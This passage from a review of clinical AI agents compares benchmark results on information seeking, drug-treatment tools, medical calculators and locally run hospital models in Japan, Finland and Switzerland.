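| Claude Opus 5 | 74% | 96% | 17% | 97% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 44% | 65% | 15% | 83% |

The main cause was errors in the final note. Both models ran their tools without an error in over 90% of consultations, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a note in the required format in only 17% and Qwen3.8-Max in 28%. Typically, the content or formatting of a field broke that field's rules. The second cause was inappropriate or missing tool calls, which occurred in 36% of consultations for Qwen3.8-Max and 26% for Claude Opus 5. These mistakes are more worrying for patient safety because they include failing to open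 a relevant document or place a necessary order.

The overall pass rate is close to the product of the three separate pass rates (4.1% for Claude Opus 5), so the three kinds of failure are nearly independent. If Claude Opus 5 had passed tool use as often as GPT-6-Astra, it would have passed about 29% of consultations overall, more than any model did.

These results contradict the idea that a larger or clinically stronger model is automatically safer as an agent, but they do not rank the models by danger to patients, because the format check ignores whether a note is correct or complete. A misplaced field could cause harm if another program or a nurse relies on it, or it could be a nuisance that a few lines of code would fix. The problem is also not inherent in flagship models, since Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Claude Opus 5, wrote 86% of its notes in the right format.

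Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, is the only model in the comparison with a stated size in the small range. It did better than its family's flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, at overall tool use (27.1% against 18.8%), mainly because more of its notes had the right format. But it did worse at clinical decisions, and it made at least one moderately misleading or potentially harmful medical statement in 24% of consultations, compared with 9% for Qwen3.8-Max. A hospital choosing between the two on tool use alone would therefore pick the model that made such statements more often. The small model ran at a higher reasoning setting, so the comparison isn't exact.

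Models that asked more questions and wrote more tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more errors of medical fact. Zhu and colleagues counted consultations with at least one such error, so a longer consultation was more likely to be counted even if each statement was equally reliable. But length cannot fully explain the differences in error rates, because MiniMax-M3.1-Flash wrote only about two and a half times as much as GPT-6-Astra and made a serious factual error in 54% of consultations, compared with 0.2% for GPT-6-Astra.

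When the team scored the same recorded consultations three times, 90% to 94% got the same overall verdict each time. The differences in tool use between these models are far too large for inconsistent scoring to explain.

### Information that nobody requested

An agent that makes no false statement and no invalid call can still go wrong by stopping before it has the facts it needs. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* by giving 32 models 20 difficult blood cancer cases, written for the study so that no model could have seen them in training. Each case has three rounds, from the first outpatient visit to planning long-term treatment. In each round, the model requests one piece of information at a time, such as a blood count, a biopsy or a genetic test. It chooses when to stop, then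 gives a diagnosis, the main alternatives and a treatment plan.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion parameters) had the lowest, 40.2%. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the third. They made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round but only 1.8 in the third. Several models requested just one or two items in the third round before answering, although that round contains the genetic results that determine treatment.

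Diagnoses often became less adequate as a result. In one case, a patient's acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, had returned after treatment. Of 29 models with a fully correct diagnosis in the first round, 26 no longer had one in the third. They usually still named the right disease but not the subtype and risk group, which the final round's stricter standard required. The decline therefore does not mean that the models became worse at diagnosis during the case.

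The language model Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reasoning of the 17 models that revealed it in full and rated 91% of the samples as high quality, so a doctor who read the reasoning would have had little warning of errors. Made-up information was rare, and stopping the search too soon was among the most common errors. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest average grade for reasoning, 6.5 out of 10, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B received 8.9. The grader was also one of the 32 models, and a Claude model received the highest grade.

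Across the 32 models, the share of available information that a model requested correlated with its accuracy at R = 0.69 (R² = 0.48), so information seeking was associated with about half of the variation in accuracy between models. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation was a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge.

The correlation doesn't establish that requesting more information makes a model more accurate. No experiment varied how much a given model requested, and a more capable model may both ask better questions and interpret the answers better. Newer models were also more accurate (R = 0.51), and their developers may have improved both abilities. A correlation between models also doesn't show that a particular model would do better on a particular case if it requested more. The measure also treats every item as equally worth requesting, whereas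 a good doctor leaves out tests that would not change the treatment.

The evidence on model size is even weaker. Among the 15 models with published parameter counts, size correlated with accuracy at R = 0.45. The reported P value of 0.046 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a positive correlation. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Only one of the 15 models, GPT-OSS-20B, is small.

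A direct test would give the same model the results it had failed to request and measure whether its answers improved. The comparison by Park and colleagues comes close, because one group of agents received the relevant chart and the other had to search for it. Supplying the chart raised the summary scores by only 0.02 to 0.05, and the agents did better at diagnosis when they searched. Missing information was therefore not the agents' main limitation, at least in those records. The blood cancer cases may differ, because a model that never orders the genetic test cannot find the result elsewhere in the chart.

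## Small models with specialised tools: drug treatment and medical calculators

The blood cancer cases showed that models often answer before requesting the facts they need. A developer can try to prevent this by giving a small model narrow tools and training it to consult them every time. Researchers report that small models with such tools have matched or beaten much larger models at choosing drugs for individual patients and calculating medical scores.

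### TxAgent and its 211 tools

In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about drugs using 211 tools. Most of the tools look up one kind of fact, such as a drug's contraindications or its dosage in elderly patients. The facts come from drug labels approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and from databases of diseases and their biology. The agent describes what it needs, and a separate retrieval model selects a few suitable tools.

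In one example, a patient takes Prozac for depression and wants to know whether it is safe to add Xolremdi, a new drug for a rare immune disorder:

1. The agent looks up Xolremdi's indications and contraindications. The label warns against combining it with drugs that the body clears through an enzyme called CYP2D6.
2. The agent doesn't yet know whether Prozac is such a drug, so it looks up Prozac's interactions and learns that CYP2D6 breaks it down.
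3. It answers that the patient should not take the two together.

Language models generated the training examples, because writing enough of them by hand would have taken too long. One group of models wrote questions and answers from drug labels. Another model solved each question step by step with real tool calls, while a helper model with access to the correct answer gave it hints. A final step checked for wrong answers, hallucinations and repetitive reasoning. This process produced 85,340 worked examples with 281,695 tool calls.

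The team left drugs approved after 2023 out of the training data and tested the agent on drugs approved in 2024. The two main benchmarks are DrugPC, which has 3,168 questions about the contents of drug labels, and TreatmentPC, which has 456 cases in which several drugs treat the disease but something about the patient, such as pregnancy, leaves only one suitable. In the version shown here, each model wrote an open-ended answer and then picked the option that best matched it.

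| Model | Parameters | Tools | DrugPC | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TxAgent | 8B | yes | 92.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671B | no | – | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | no | 66.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | no | 52.8% | 49.6% |
| ToolACE-8B | 8B | yes | 32.7% | 13.4% |

The large models had to answer from memory about drugs that their training data may not have covered, while TxAgent could open the labels the questions came from. The result shows that a small model that looks things up can beat a large one that doesn't, but it is little evidence of which one reasons better.

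TxAgent's accuracy depends heavily on access to the drug labels. In one of the team's own experiments, GPT-4o replaced the tools and answered each call from memory, and TxAgent's score on the multiple-choice version of DrugPC fell from 93.8% to 72.7%. GPT-4o alone scored 76.4% on the same questions, so TxAgent had no advantage without the real labels.

Access to tools is not enough either. ToolACE-8B, which another team trained for general tool use from the same Llama model, had all 211 tools in this evaluation. It still gave no valid answer to 61% of the open-ended DrugPC questions, often because it repeated its first call until it ran out of turns.

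### ATHENA-R1 and the tools that GPT-5 ignored

*An AI agent for treatment reasoning over a biomedical tool universe* (Gao, Noori and colleagues, 2026) describes TxAgent's successor, ATHENA-R1, which has 212 tools. It is built on Qwen3-8B, which also has 8 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on generated examples and then used reinforcement learning, as Knorr and colleagues did for questions about patient records. The reward depended on both the answer and how the agent reached it, including whether it gathered evidence, took its argument values from the available information and avoided repeating itself. Fine-tuning raised its score on TreatmentPC from 39.2% to 66.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74.8%.

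The paper's headline figure is higher, at 82.9%, compared with 72.2% for GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in 2025. GPT-5 had no tools in that comparison, so the team also tested it with them:

| Model and condition | TreatmentPC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 72.2% |
| GPT-5 with optional tools | 66.9% |
| GPT-5, at least one call required | 70.2% |
| ATHENA-R1, GPT-5 matches its answer to an option | 82.9% |
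| ATHENA-R1 matches its own answer to an option | 74.8% |

When the tools were optional, GPT-5 used them on only 1% of the 456 cases, or about five, yet its score fell by the equivalent of 24 cases. The tools' output therefore can't explain most of the drop. The tool descriptions may have distracted the model, or some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Because GPT-5 so rarely used the tools, this condition hardly tests what it can do with evidence from them.

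Requiring a tool call is a better test, but still a weak one, because a single call would satisfy the requirement and the question about Prozac needs at least two drugs looked up. GPT-5 also had no training with these tools, while ATHENA-R1 was trained on tens of thousands of examples. Gao, Noori and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 lacked a learned capacity to reason over tool outputs. Their results show that GPT-5 did not look up evidence when tool calls were optional and that requiring a call did not help, but they don't show how well it reasons once it has the right drug label.

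The size of ATHENA-R1's lead also depends on which model matches its free-text answers to the answer options. The lead is 10.7 percentage points when GPT-5 does this for both models, but 2.6 points, or about 12 cases, when ATHENA-R1 matches its own answers. The smaller lead could be due to chance. One reason to prefer the larger figure is that a small model may match a correct answer to the wrong option. But GPT-5 might also turn a vague answer into a correct choice by adding information the answer lacked.

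The paper states that GPT-5 did the conversion for all the comparison scores, but the figures for DeepSeek-R1 and ToolACE-8B are the same as in 2025, when each model chose its own option. If the team reused the 2025 figures, they are too low to compare fairly with 82.9%. When each agent chose its own option, ATHENA-R1 scored 74.8% on TreatmentPC, no better than TxAgent's 75.0% a year earlier.

In a blinded comparison, experts from rare disease organisations preferred ATHENA-R1's answer for accuracy in 58% of 110 evaluations and for how easily they could follow the reasoning in 95%. The competing answer usually came from untrained Qwen3-8B, so the comparison does not show how ATHENA-R1 performs against a large model.

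Access to drug labels doesn't guarantee a safe answer. In one hospital case, a woman with severe asthma needed a beta-blocker after a heart attack. ATHENA-R1 ruled out propranolol because it can narrow the airways, but it listed carvedilol as one of three better choices. Carvedilol can narrow the airways too, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication. Two of the three physicians who rated the answer gave it average marks above 4 out of 5, and the third gave it an average of 2.17.

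### Tools or fine-tuning?

TxAgent and ATHENA-R1 gained tools and training together. An entry to CURE-Bench, a 2025 competition with similar questions about treatment, makes it possible to separate the two. *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025) reports the accuracy of GPT-4.1, a model of undisclosed size, with and without each:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 67.1% | 69.6% |

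Fine-tuning added about 15 points and tools added about 2, and each gain was about the same with or without the other. Before any tuning, small local models scored 41.0% to 50.7%, and the best was only 1.3 points behind GPT-4.1.

Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge*, audited the logs of their own entry for 2,079 questions. They found 342,515 tool calls that failed because a required argument was missing, or about 165 per question. Because the tools mostly didn't work, the 2-point gain from using them is weak evidence of how much working tools would help with questions about treatment. Checking each call against the tool's specification would have exposed the problem early.

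The audit also reports that 154 of 155 repeated questions received a different answer letter. The repeated questions probably listed their options in a different order, in which case a different letter could be the same answer. Demirhan and colleagues treat the result as extreme instability, but instability would not explain a figure this high, because even an agent guessing at random among four letters would repeat its letter about a quarter of the time.

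Other entrants benefited more from their tools. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *CureAgent*, tested Google's Gemini models with and without web search on the competition's second test set. They did not fine-tune the models, whose sizes are undisclosed.

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.0% | 81.3% |
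| TxAgent (8B, with its own tools) | – | 69.3% |

Large models can therefore benefit from a tool without special training, at least when the tool is as familiar as web search. With search, the two Pro models clearly beat TxAgent, which makes it less likely that GPT-5's result reflects a general inability of large models to use evidence.

### Evidence found but not used

Xie and Zhang also studied 73 questions that TxAgent got wrong. About two thirds of the errors were failures of reasoning or retrieval, and in most of these the agent had retrieved enough evidence but ignored it in its answer. Such answers are unfaithful to the retrieved text, and a reader could not detect the error from a log that shows only successful tool calls.

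When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answer from TxAgent's tool results, accuracy rose to 74.7%, higher than either model reached alone. This suggests that reading the evidence may be TxAgent's weak point. The team's best system reached 83.8%, but it needed 30 runs of TxAgent and three of Gemini with web search for each question. It would also send clinical text to a provider, which removes the main reason for running a small model locally.

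A small model may be good enough to answer questions from text that another model has retrieved. In *MedAI*, Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025) gave several other models the text that TxAgent had retrieved. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models beat TxAgent, but Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters each, also did well. TxAgent's tool calls often went wrong. It repeated calls because it had formatted argument names incorrectly, and it sometimes chose the wrong tool when the retrieval model had returned a better one.

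Adding tools can raise or lower an agent's accuracy. TxAgent's accuracy on multiple-choice TreatmentPC rose from 71.7% with a tenth of its tools to 86.8% with all of them. But when Xie and Zhang replaced the toolbox with a newer version containing more than 600 tools, accuracy on the competition's validation questions fell from 92.0% to 87.5%. TxAgent had been trained on the original tools, so a hospital that adds its own tools to a specialised agent should test it again.

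### How a medical score goes wrong

Medical calculators turn facts about a patient into a number, such as a risk score or an equivalent dose. A language model that does this by itself can misremember the rule (for example, by using the wrong age threshold), take a wrong value from the patient's notes, or make an arithmetic mistake. A correct calculator tool removes errors in the rule and the arithmetic, but it still accepts wrong values if they are correctly formatted. Someone also has to choose a calculator that suits the patient.

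*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes a case involving the HEART score. This score estimates the risk of a serious heart problem in a patient with chest pain, giving 0 to 2 points for each of five items. The patient is a 47-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure who takes atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The model recorded that he did not have high cholesterol, because the notes never mention it directly.

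| Item | Patient | Correct points | Points with the missed input |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | 0 | 0 |
| Heart tracing (ECG) | Normal | 0 | 0 |
| Age | 47 (45 to 64 scores 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Risk factors | Diabetes, high blood pressure, high cholesterol (three or more score 2, one or two score 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Troponin, a sign of heart damage | More than three times the limit | 2 | 2 |
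| **Total** | | **5** | **4** |

The calculator applied the rule and added the points correctly, but the result was wrong because of one missed input. The other seven inputs listed for this case were right, so argument accuracy would be 88%. The error is mild here because the correct score of 5 and the calculated score of 4 both count as moderate risk. If the patient's troponin had been only slightly raised, which is worth 1 point, the same missed input would have lowered the score from 4 to 3. A score of 3 counts as low risk, and doctors often send low-risk patients home.

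The expected answer is debatable. Doctors often prescribe statins such as atorvastatin to people with diabetes regardless of their cholesterol level. The prescription therefore suggests high cholesterol but doesn't prove it, so a careful agent would ask whether the patient has it.

### A large model writes the calculators, a small one reads the notes

Zhong and colleagues divided the work between two models. GPT-5.5, a large proprietary model, looked up the rules for 55 calculators and wrote each one as a short Python program. The software tested every program on eight examples and returned any errors for up to four rounds of repair. Qwen3-8B then only had to extract the values from each patient's notes, and the saved program did the calculation.

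The table shows the results on 1,100 test cases. The last two rows come from other teams, and the GLM-4.7 result covers only part of the test set.

| Method | Model | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Qwen3-8B | 8B | 14.0% |
| One worked example in the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 38.4% |
| One worked example in the prompt | Qwen3-8B | 8B | 62.7% |
| Fine-tuned, no tools | Qwen3-8B | 8B | 69.5% |
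| Calculator tools, no fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 8B | 83.7% |
| Calculator tools and fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | 8B | 86.7% |
| Calculator's rules in the prompt | GLM-4.7 | 355B | 85.5% |
| Writes and runs its own Python code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | undisclosed | 86.2% |

Tools mattered more than fine-tuning here, the reverse of the result for the CURE-Bench entry. Tools added 17 points to the fine-tuned model, while fine-tuning added 3 points to the model that already had tools. This is probably because the tools had passed tests before use and handled the steps at which the small model was worst. Part of the gain for the model without fine-tuning came from its prompt, which listed the required fields and included three examples.

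With tools, the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as much larger models. Zhong and colleagues rightly say that its half-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 does not establish an advantage. They did not test a larger model as the extractor with the same programs. The two 8-billion-parameter models given one worked example and no tools differed by 24 points, so parameter count is a poor guide to performance even among models without tools.

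The small model's final score also depended on the large model that wrote its calculators. The score fell to 76.2% when Qwen3.5-Plus wrote them instead of GPT-5.5, and to 73.3% when GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking up the rules or repairing errors. This dependence may be acceptable to a hospital, since writing a calculator does not require real patient data. The notes can stay on local hardware, where extraction and calculation took 2.6 seconds per case on two graphics processors.

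Of the 146 wrong answers, 80 involved a wrongly extracted value and 66 came from the programs or the format of their output. One program, which converted doses between steroids, checked whether a drug's name contained "cortisone" before it checked for "hydrocortisone", so it treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.03. The eight tests missed this error. Unlike a language model's slip in arithmetic, which may affect one patient, it would recur for every patient on hydrocortisone until somebody noticed. Hospitals should therefore have someone check such programs line by line, which is feasible for 55 short calculators. The experiment tested new patients only on calculators that already had programs, so it does not show how the system would handle a new calculator.

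### When the agent must choose the calculator

In those tests the question named the calculator, but Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RiskAgent*, trained LLaMA-3-8B to choose among 387 risk calculators as well as fill in their inputs. On the team's own multiple-choice benchmark, it correctly answered 78.3% of questions about risk categories and 76.3% of questions about numbers. GPT-4o, without the calculators, scored 50.7% and 38.4%. The team had made the questions by running those same calculators, so a model with access to them could obtain the exact answer, while GPT-4o had to estimate it.

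RiskAgent picked the right calculator for 93% to 98% of questions but extracted the inputs correctly for only 68% to 71%.

On an outside test, the original version of MedCalc-Bench, RiskAgent still beat larger open-weight models such as Mixtral-8x7B (47 billion parameters), but it lost its lead over GPT-4o. There the method raised LLaMA-3-8B from 16.4% to 27.3%, and GPT-4o from 46.1% to 67.7%. GPT-4o without the tools beat the small model with them, and it gained twice as many points once it had them. (The 86.7% for Qwen3-8B comes from a corrected version of this benchmark, so it is not comparable.)

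*MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic. In each of 118 tasks, a doctor describes a problem, such as how to judge the risk to a patient with chest pain, without naming a calculator. The agent has to work out which scores are needed, query a database for the patient's data and compute the results. It can search the web and run Python code, but it has no ready-made calculators. The table shows the share of the required calculators that the agent chose, the share of the required inputs it found, the share of its calculations that were correct, and how often it ran Python.

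| Model | Parameters | Right calculators | Inputs found | Correct results | Python calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | undisclosed | 66.7% | 71.1% | 33.9% | 3.93 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 59.8% | 53.1% | 26.7% | 0.06 |
| GLM-4.7 | 355B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 15.6% | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 235B | 41.7% | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 28.9% | 23.9% | 6.0% | 0.93 |
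| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | 20.0% | 9.3% | 3.1% | 0.13 |
| CalcMate-4B (trained for the task) | 4B | 57.0% | 71.1% | 15.0% | 7.32 |
| CalcMate-30B (trained for the task) | 30B | 65.7% | 75.3% | 20.1% | 8.21 |

Among the three untrained Qwen3 models, every score rose with size. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than the untrained 235-billion-parameter one. It learned from the training examples to look up each calculator's definition, query the database and run code for every calculation. These steps make it slower because their text accumulates in its input.

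The larger CalcMate matched Claude Opus 4.5 at choosing calculators and found slightly more of the inputs, but far fewer of its results were correct. Running Python prevents arithmetic errors, but the model still has to write the formula and can get it wrong. Tested calculators, like those GPT-5.5 wrote for Qwen3-8B, would prevent many of these formula errors.

GPT-5 ran Python only about once every 17 tasks, and it also made little use of the drug tools. But it queried the database almost four times per task, probably because it could get a patient's data only by looking it up, whereas it could attempt a formula or a drug question from memory. Answering from memory is risky in medicine, because a model can confidently apply a rule that it has learned incorrectly or that has changed.

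Calling tools more often does not necessarily produce better answers. Llama-3.1-70B ran Python 3.41 times per task, but only 1.0% of its results were correct. Some large models do call tools when needed, and GPT-6-Astra rarely missed a necessary call in TeleMedBench. A hospital can easily check for missed calls by counting how often an agent answers without opening the label or running the calculator.

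## Local models tested in hospitals

In 2026, teams in Japan, Finland and Switzerland published tests of open-weight models running on local machines. Tests like these can show how a model handles a hospital's own documents, in its own language, on hardware it can afford, which public benchmarks can't. Only the model in the Japanese test could call tools. In the Finnish and Swiss tests, the models read text that the researchers had put in the prompt.

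### A large model on one hospital server

Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo keeps patient data inside a closed network, which rules out models hosted by outside providers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes LLENS, an agent platform that has run on that network since 14 September 2026. LLENS runs a large model locally, Kimi K2.6, which has 1,027 billion parameters, of which 32 billion are active per token. The model's files take up 595 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter. The whole platform fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors and 1,128 gigabytes of graphics memory. With 16 requests running at once, the processors draw about 2.3 kilowatts.

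The team considered three open-weight models that fit on the server. On the text-only questions of the 2026 Japanese medical licensing exam, Kimi K2.6 scored 369 of 382 points, while GLM-5.1 (754 billion parameters) and DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion) scored 370 each. The team chose Kimi K2.6 because it can read images and leaves enough memory for several long requests at once. Without image input, the agent would be unable to read a scanned referral letter or check a chart it had drawn. On the full exam, Kimi K2.6 scored 480 of 500 points, 13 fewer than the best cloud models.

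### Fixed retrieval against agent-driven search

To test how well the model finds information, Enda and colleagues used a collection of 7,954 files. It contains Japan's medical fee schedule, treatment guidelines, a scale for grading side effects of cancer treatment, and the hospital's own manuals, but no patient records. The team wrote 180 questions in Japanese, using Claude models for the first drafts, and the model answered each one three times in five configurations:

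- With no documents, it had only the question.
- With fixed retrieval, a program ran one keyword search using the question's own wording and gave the model the ten best passages, each up to 2,000 characters long. The model made no tool calls.
- With document tools, the model could list, search and read the files itself.
- With a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, it could process the files with code.
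- In the last configuration, it had both the document tools and the sandbox.

A program compared each answer with a reference answer. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the number of questions of each type in brackets.

| Configuration | All (180) | One fact (73) | Several sources (39) | Filtering or counting (30) | Answer not in the files (18) | Seconds per question | Tool calls per question |
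|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0% | 100% | not reported | none |
| Fixed retrieval | 81.3% | 96.3% | 91.5% | 16.7% | 96.3% | not reported | none |
| Document tools | 94.6% | 99.5% | 96.6% | 74.4% | 98.1% | 28.3 | 7.9 |
| Sandbox | 97.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 91.1% | 94.4% | 34.3 | 7.8 |
| Both | 97.2% | 100% | 98.3% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 26.2 | 7.0 |

The other 20 questions concerned figures, tables and editions of documents, and the model answered all of them correctly whenever it had tools.

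The agent with both sets of tools beat fixed retrieval by 16 percentage points. Three quarters of that gain came from the 30 questions that required filtering or counting, such as finding every diagnosis group whose second payment period lasts at least 30 days. On the remaining questions, fixed retrieval scored 94% and the agent 99%. For questions about a single fact, the difference was 3.7 points and could be due to chance. A hospital whose staff mostly look up individual rules might do nearly as well with a simple search.

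Fixed retrieval failed at counting partly because the search missed documents. In 49 of 81 attempts, the search did not find every document needed for the answer, and the model answered all 49 incorrectly. In the other 32, the search found at least one passage from each needed document, but the model answered only 12 correctly. A long table may not fit in a 2,000-character passage, so the search could have returned the wrong part of it.

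The agent was also more consistent, answering 169 of the 180 questions correctly on all three attempts (a pass^3 of 94%), compared with 143 (79%) for fixed retrieval. It needed about 4.5 tool calls and 13 seconds to look up a single fact, but about 14 calls and 64 seconds to filter or count. Fixed retrieval was presumably faster because it calls the model only once, but the team did not report its time.

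The comparison favours the agent somewhat. The fixed retrieval did not search by meaning or try again with different words, and a better search program would probably close part of the gap. Only the agent received a description of the collection and short guides to its parts. The people who wrote the questions had also built the collection.

### Questions the documents could not answer

A model that makes up a hospital rule could mislead staff even if its medical knowledge is good. Kimi K2.6 was instructed not to guess hospital-specific values, and without documents it generally answered that the information was unavailable. That answer was correct for the 18 questions that the collection did not cover. With both sets of tools, it reported the gap in 53 of 54 attempts at those questions, counted after the team corrected a grading error.

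This looks much better than the results of the local models that Tzanis and Klontzas tested, which often filled in missing values. But those models were much smaller and had no instruction to leave missing values open. Enda and colleagues tested document search with only one model, so their results can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of model size. They also did not count how many wrong answers contained invented information.

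In a separate test, the team ran the agent four times on each of 13 work tasks and checked whether it used the expected tools. It did so in every run of 12 tasks. The other task was to plot a year of patient falls by ward, and in two of the four runs the agent never gave the user the chart file. The team did not grade the answers in this test, so an agent could pass by calling the right tools and still make a mistake.

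Staff currently have to export patient data and attach the file themselves because the connection to the hospital's record system is unfinished. The 97.2% therefore does not measure how often the agent would pick the wrong laboratory code or the wrong patient.

### Reading Finnish patient records

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real patient records but gave them no tools. The records came from 183 patients who had undergone screening, diagnosis or treatment for breast cancer in Pirkanmaa, the region around Tampere. A breast cancer specialist supplied the answers to 1,664 questions, such as which breast had the tumour and whether the cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Each prompt contained the patient's whole record, the question and the possible answers.

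The longest record had fewer than 27,000 tokens, so a model could read any patient's whole record at once. In FHIR-AgentBench, a patient's record averages about 3 million tokens. The Finnish authority that supplied the shorter records had already done much of the searching an agent would have to do, because it had removed everything unrelated to breast cancer.

The team selected 16 models but could run only 14 on its two graphics processors, which had 160 gigabytes of memory in total. One of the two models it left out was GPT-OSS-20B, whose 20 billion parameters need only about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Processing the long records must have used up the remaining memory, and more efficient software might have run the model.

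The table shows eight of the models at 16 bits per parameter. "Same answer" is the share of questions on which a model's answer did not change after the team reworded them.

| Model | Parameters | Correct | Wrong per 1,000 questions | Same answer | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 95.3% | 47 | 97.3% | 148 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30B (3B active) | 95.1% | 49 | 97.7% | 62 GB |
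| Gemma-3-27B | 27B | 92.7% | 73 | 96.3% | 72 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 32B | 92.7% | 73 | 94.7% | 78 GB |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 91.1% | 89 | 95.3% | 15 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 79.9% | 201 | 94.2% | 23 GB |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4B | 72.6% | 274 | 83.2% | 18 GB |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 7B | 50.4% | 496 | 43.4% | 23 GB |

Qwen3-4B scored 4.2 percentage points below Llama-3.1-70B, which means 42 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, or nearly twice as many as the larger model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is small enough to run on local hardware, matched Llama-3.1-70B. Scores generally rose with size within a family, but the choice of family mattered as much. Qwen3-4B beat Llama-3.1-8B, which has twice as many parameters, by 11 points.

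The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model barely outperformed a simple program that chose whichever option appeared most often in the record (45.4%). Models of the same family with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 92.7% and 94.8%, so reasoning itself was probably not the cause of the smaller model's low score. But reasoning made answers slower. The 70-billion-parameter version took up to 153 seconds, while the ordinary Llama models of that size took at most 20.

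A model can be consistent and still be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on only 5.8% of the reworded questions but got 20.1% of the original ones wrong, so it must have been wrong both times on at least 14% of the questions. A doctor who checks an answer by rewording the question would not catch those errors.

### Which errors mattered

Saukkoriipi and colleagues had the specialist review all 78 Llama-3.1-70B answers that the grading program had marked wrong. Of these, 48 could have affected diagnosis or treatment, 15 were harmless mistakes and 15 were correct. About 2.9% of all the model's answers therefore contained a clinically significant error. In 16 cases, the model answered one wording of a question correctly but made a clinically significant error on the other.

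The models did best on facts stated outright in the record, such as which side the tumour was on. Their accuracy varied most, from 4.7% to 98.7%, on whether the patient had received treatment before surgery, which requires working out the order of events.

These scores apply only to questions with a clear answer. The specialist labelled 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and the two sets of labels differed on 12.6% of them. The team dropped those questions, but a doctor using such a system would ask ambiguous questions too. Listing the possible answers in the prompt may also have made the task easier and the answers more consistent.

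Hospitals could have a person check a model's uncertain answers if its confidence were reliable. The team tested this using the probability that each model assigned to each answer option. Llama-3.3-70B's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 4 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B's by 12, although the two models were about equally accurate. Llama-3.1-70B was mostly underconfident, so staff would have to check many correct answers.

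### Compression changes the choice of model

Many hospitals would have to compress these models to run them. At four bits per parameter, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed at most 20.5 gigabytes of memory and still answered 94.1% of the questions correctly. Uncompressed Qwen3-4B needed up to 15 gigabytes and scored 91.1%. Compressing it to four bits lowered its score to 85.3%. A hospital with a single 24-gigabyte graphics processor would therefore get more accurate answers from the compressed larger model.

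Compression to eight bits lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score to 65.1%, although the model had scored 92.1% at four bits. A reasoning model of the same size fell from 94.8% to 11.2% with eight-bit compression. Eight bits preserve more information than four, so lost precision can't fully explain these drops. The cause may be how the compression software handled these particular models.

### Lookup and judgment in Lausanne

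Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland tested six small models on French documents, without giving them worked examples or tools. The tasks ranged from finding a planted sentence to proposing a treatment. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) reports that the models did well at simple lookup but poorly at almost every task that required judgment.

For the lookup test, the researchers used 500 discharge letters of 1,000 to 3,000 words. In half of them, they inserted the sentences "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" far apart. They then asked the model what colour the dinosaur was, which required it to connect the two sentences.

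In another test, the models had to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in 400 letters from the oncology department. The table gives the F1 scores (maximum 1) for both tasks. Each model also translated 20 letters into English, and the last column shows how many of those translations contained at least one hallucination.

| Model | Parameters | Dinosaur lookup | Side effects | Translations with a hallucination |
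|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24B | 0.997 | 0.29 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 0.928 | 0.35 | 2 of 20 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 (medical) | 14B | 0.760 | 0.26 | 11 of 20 |
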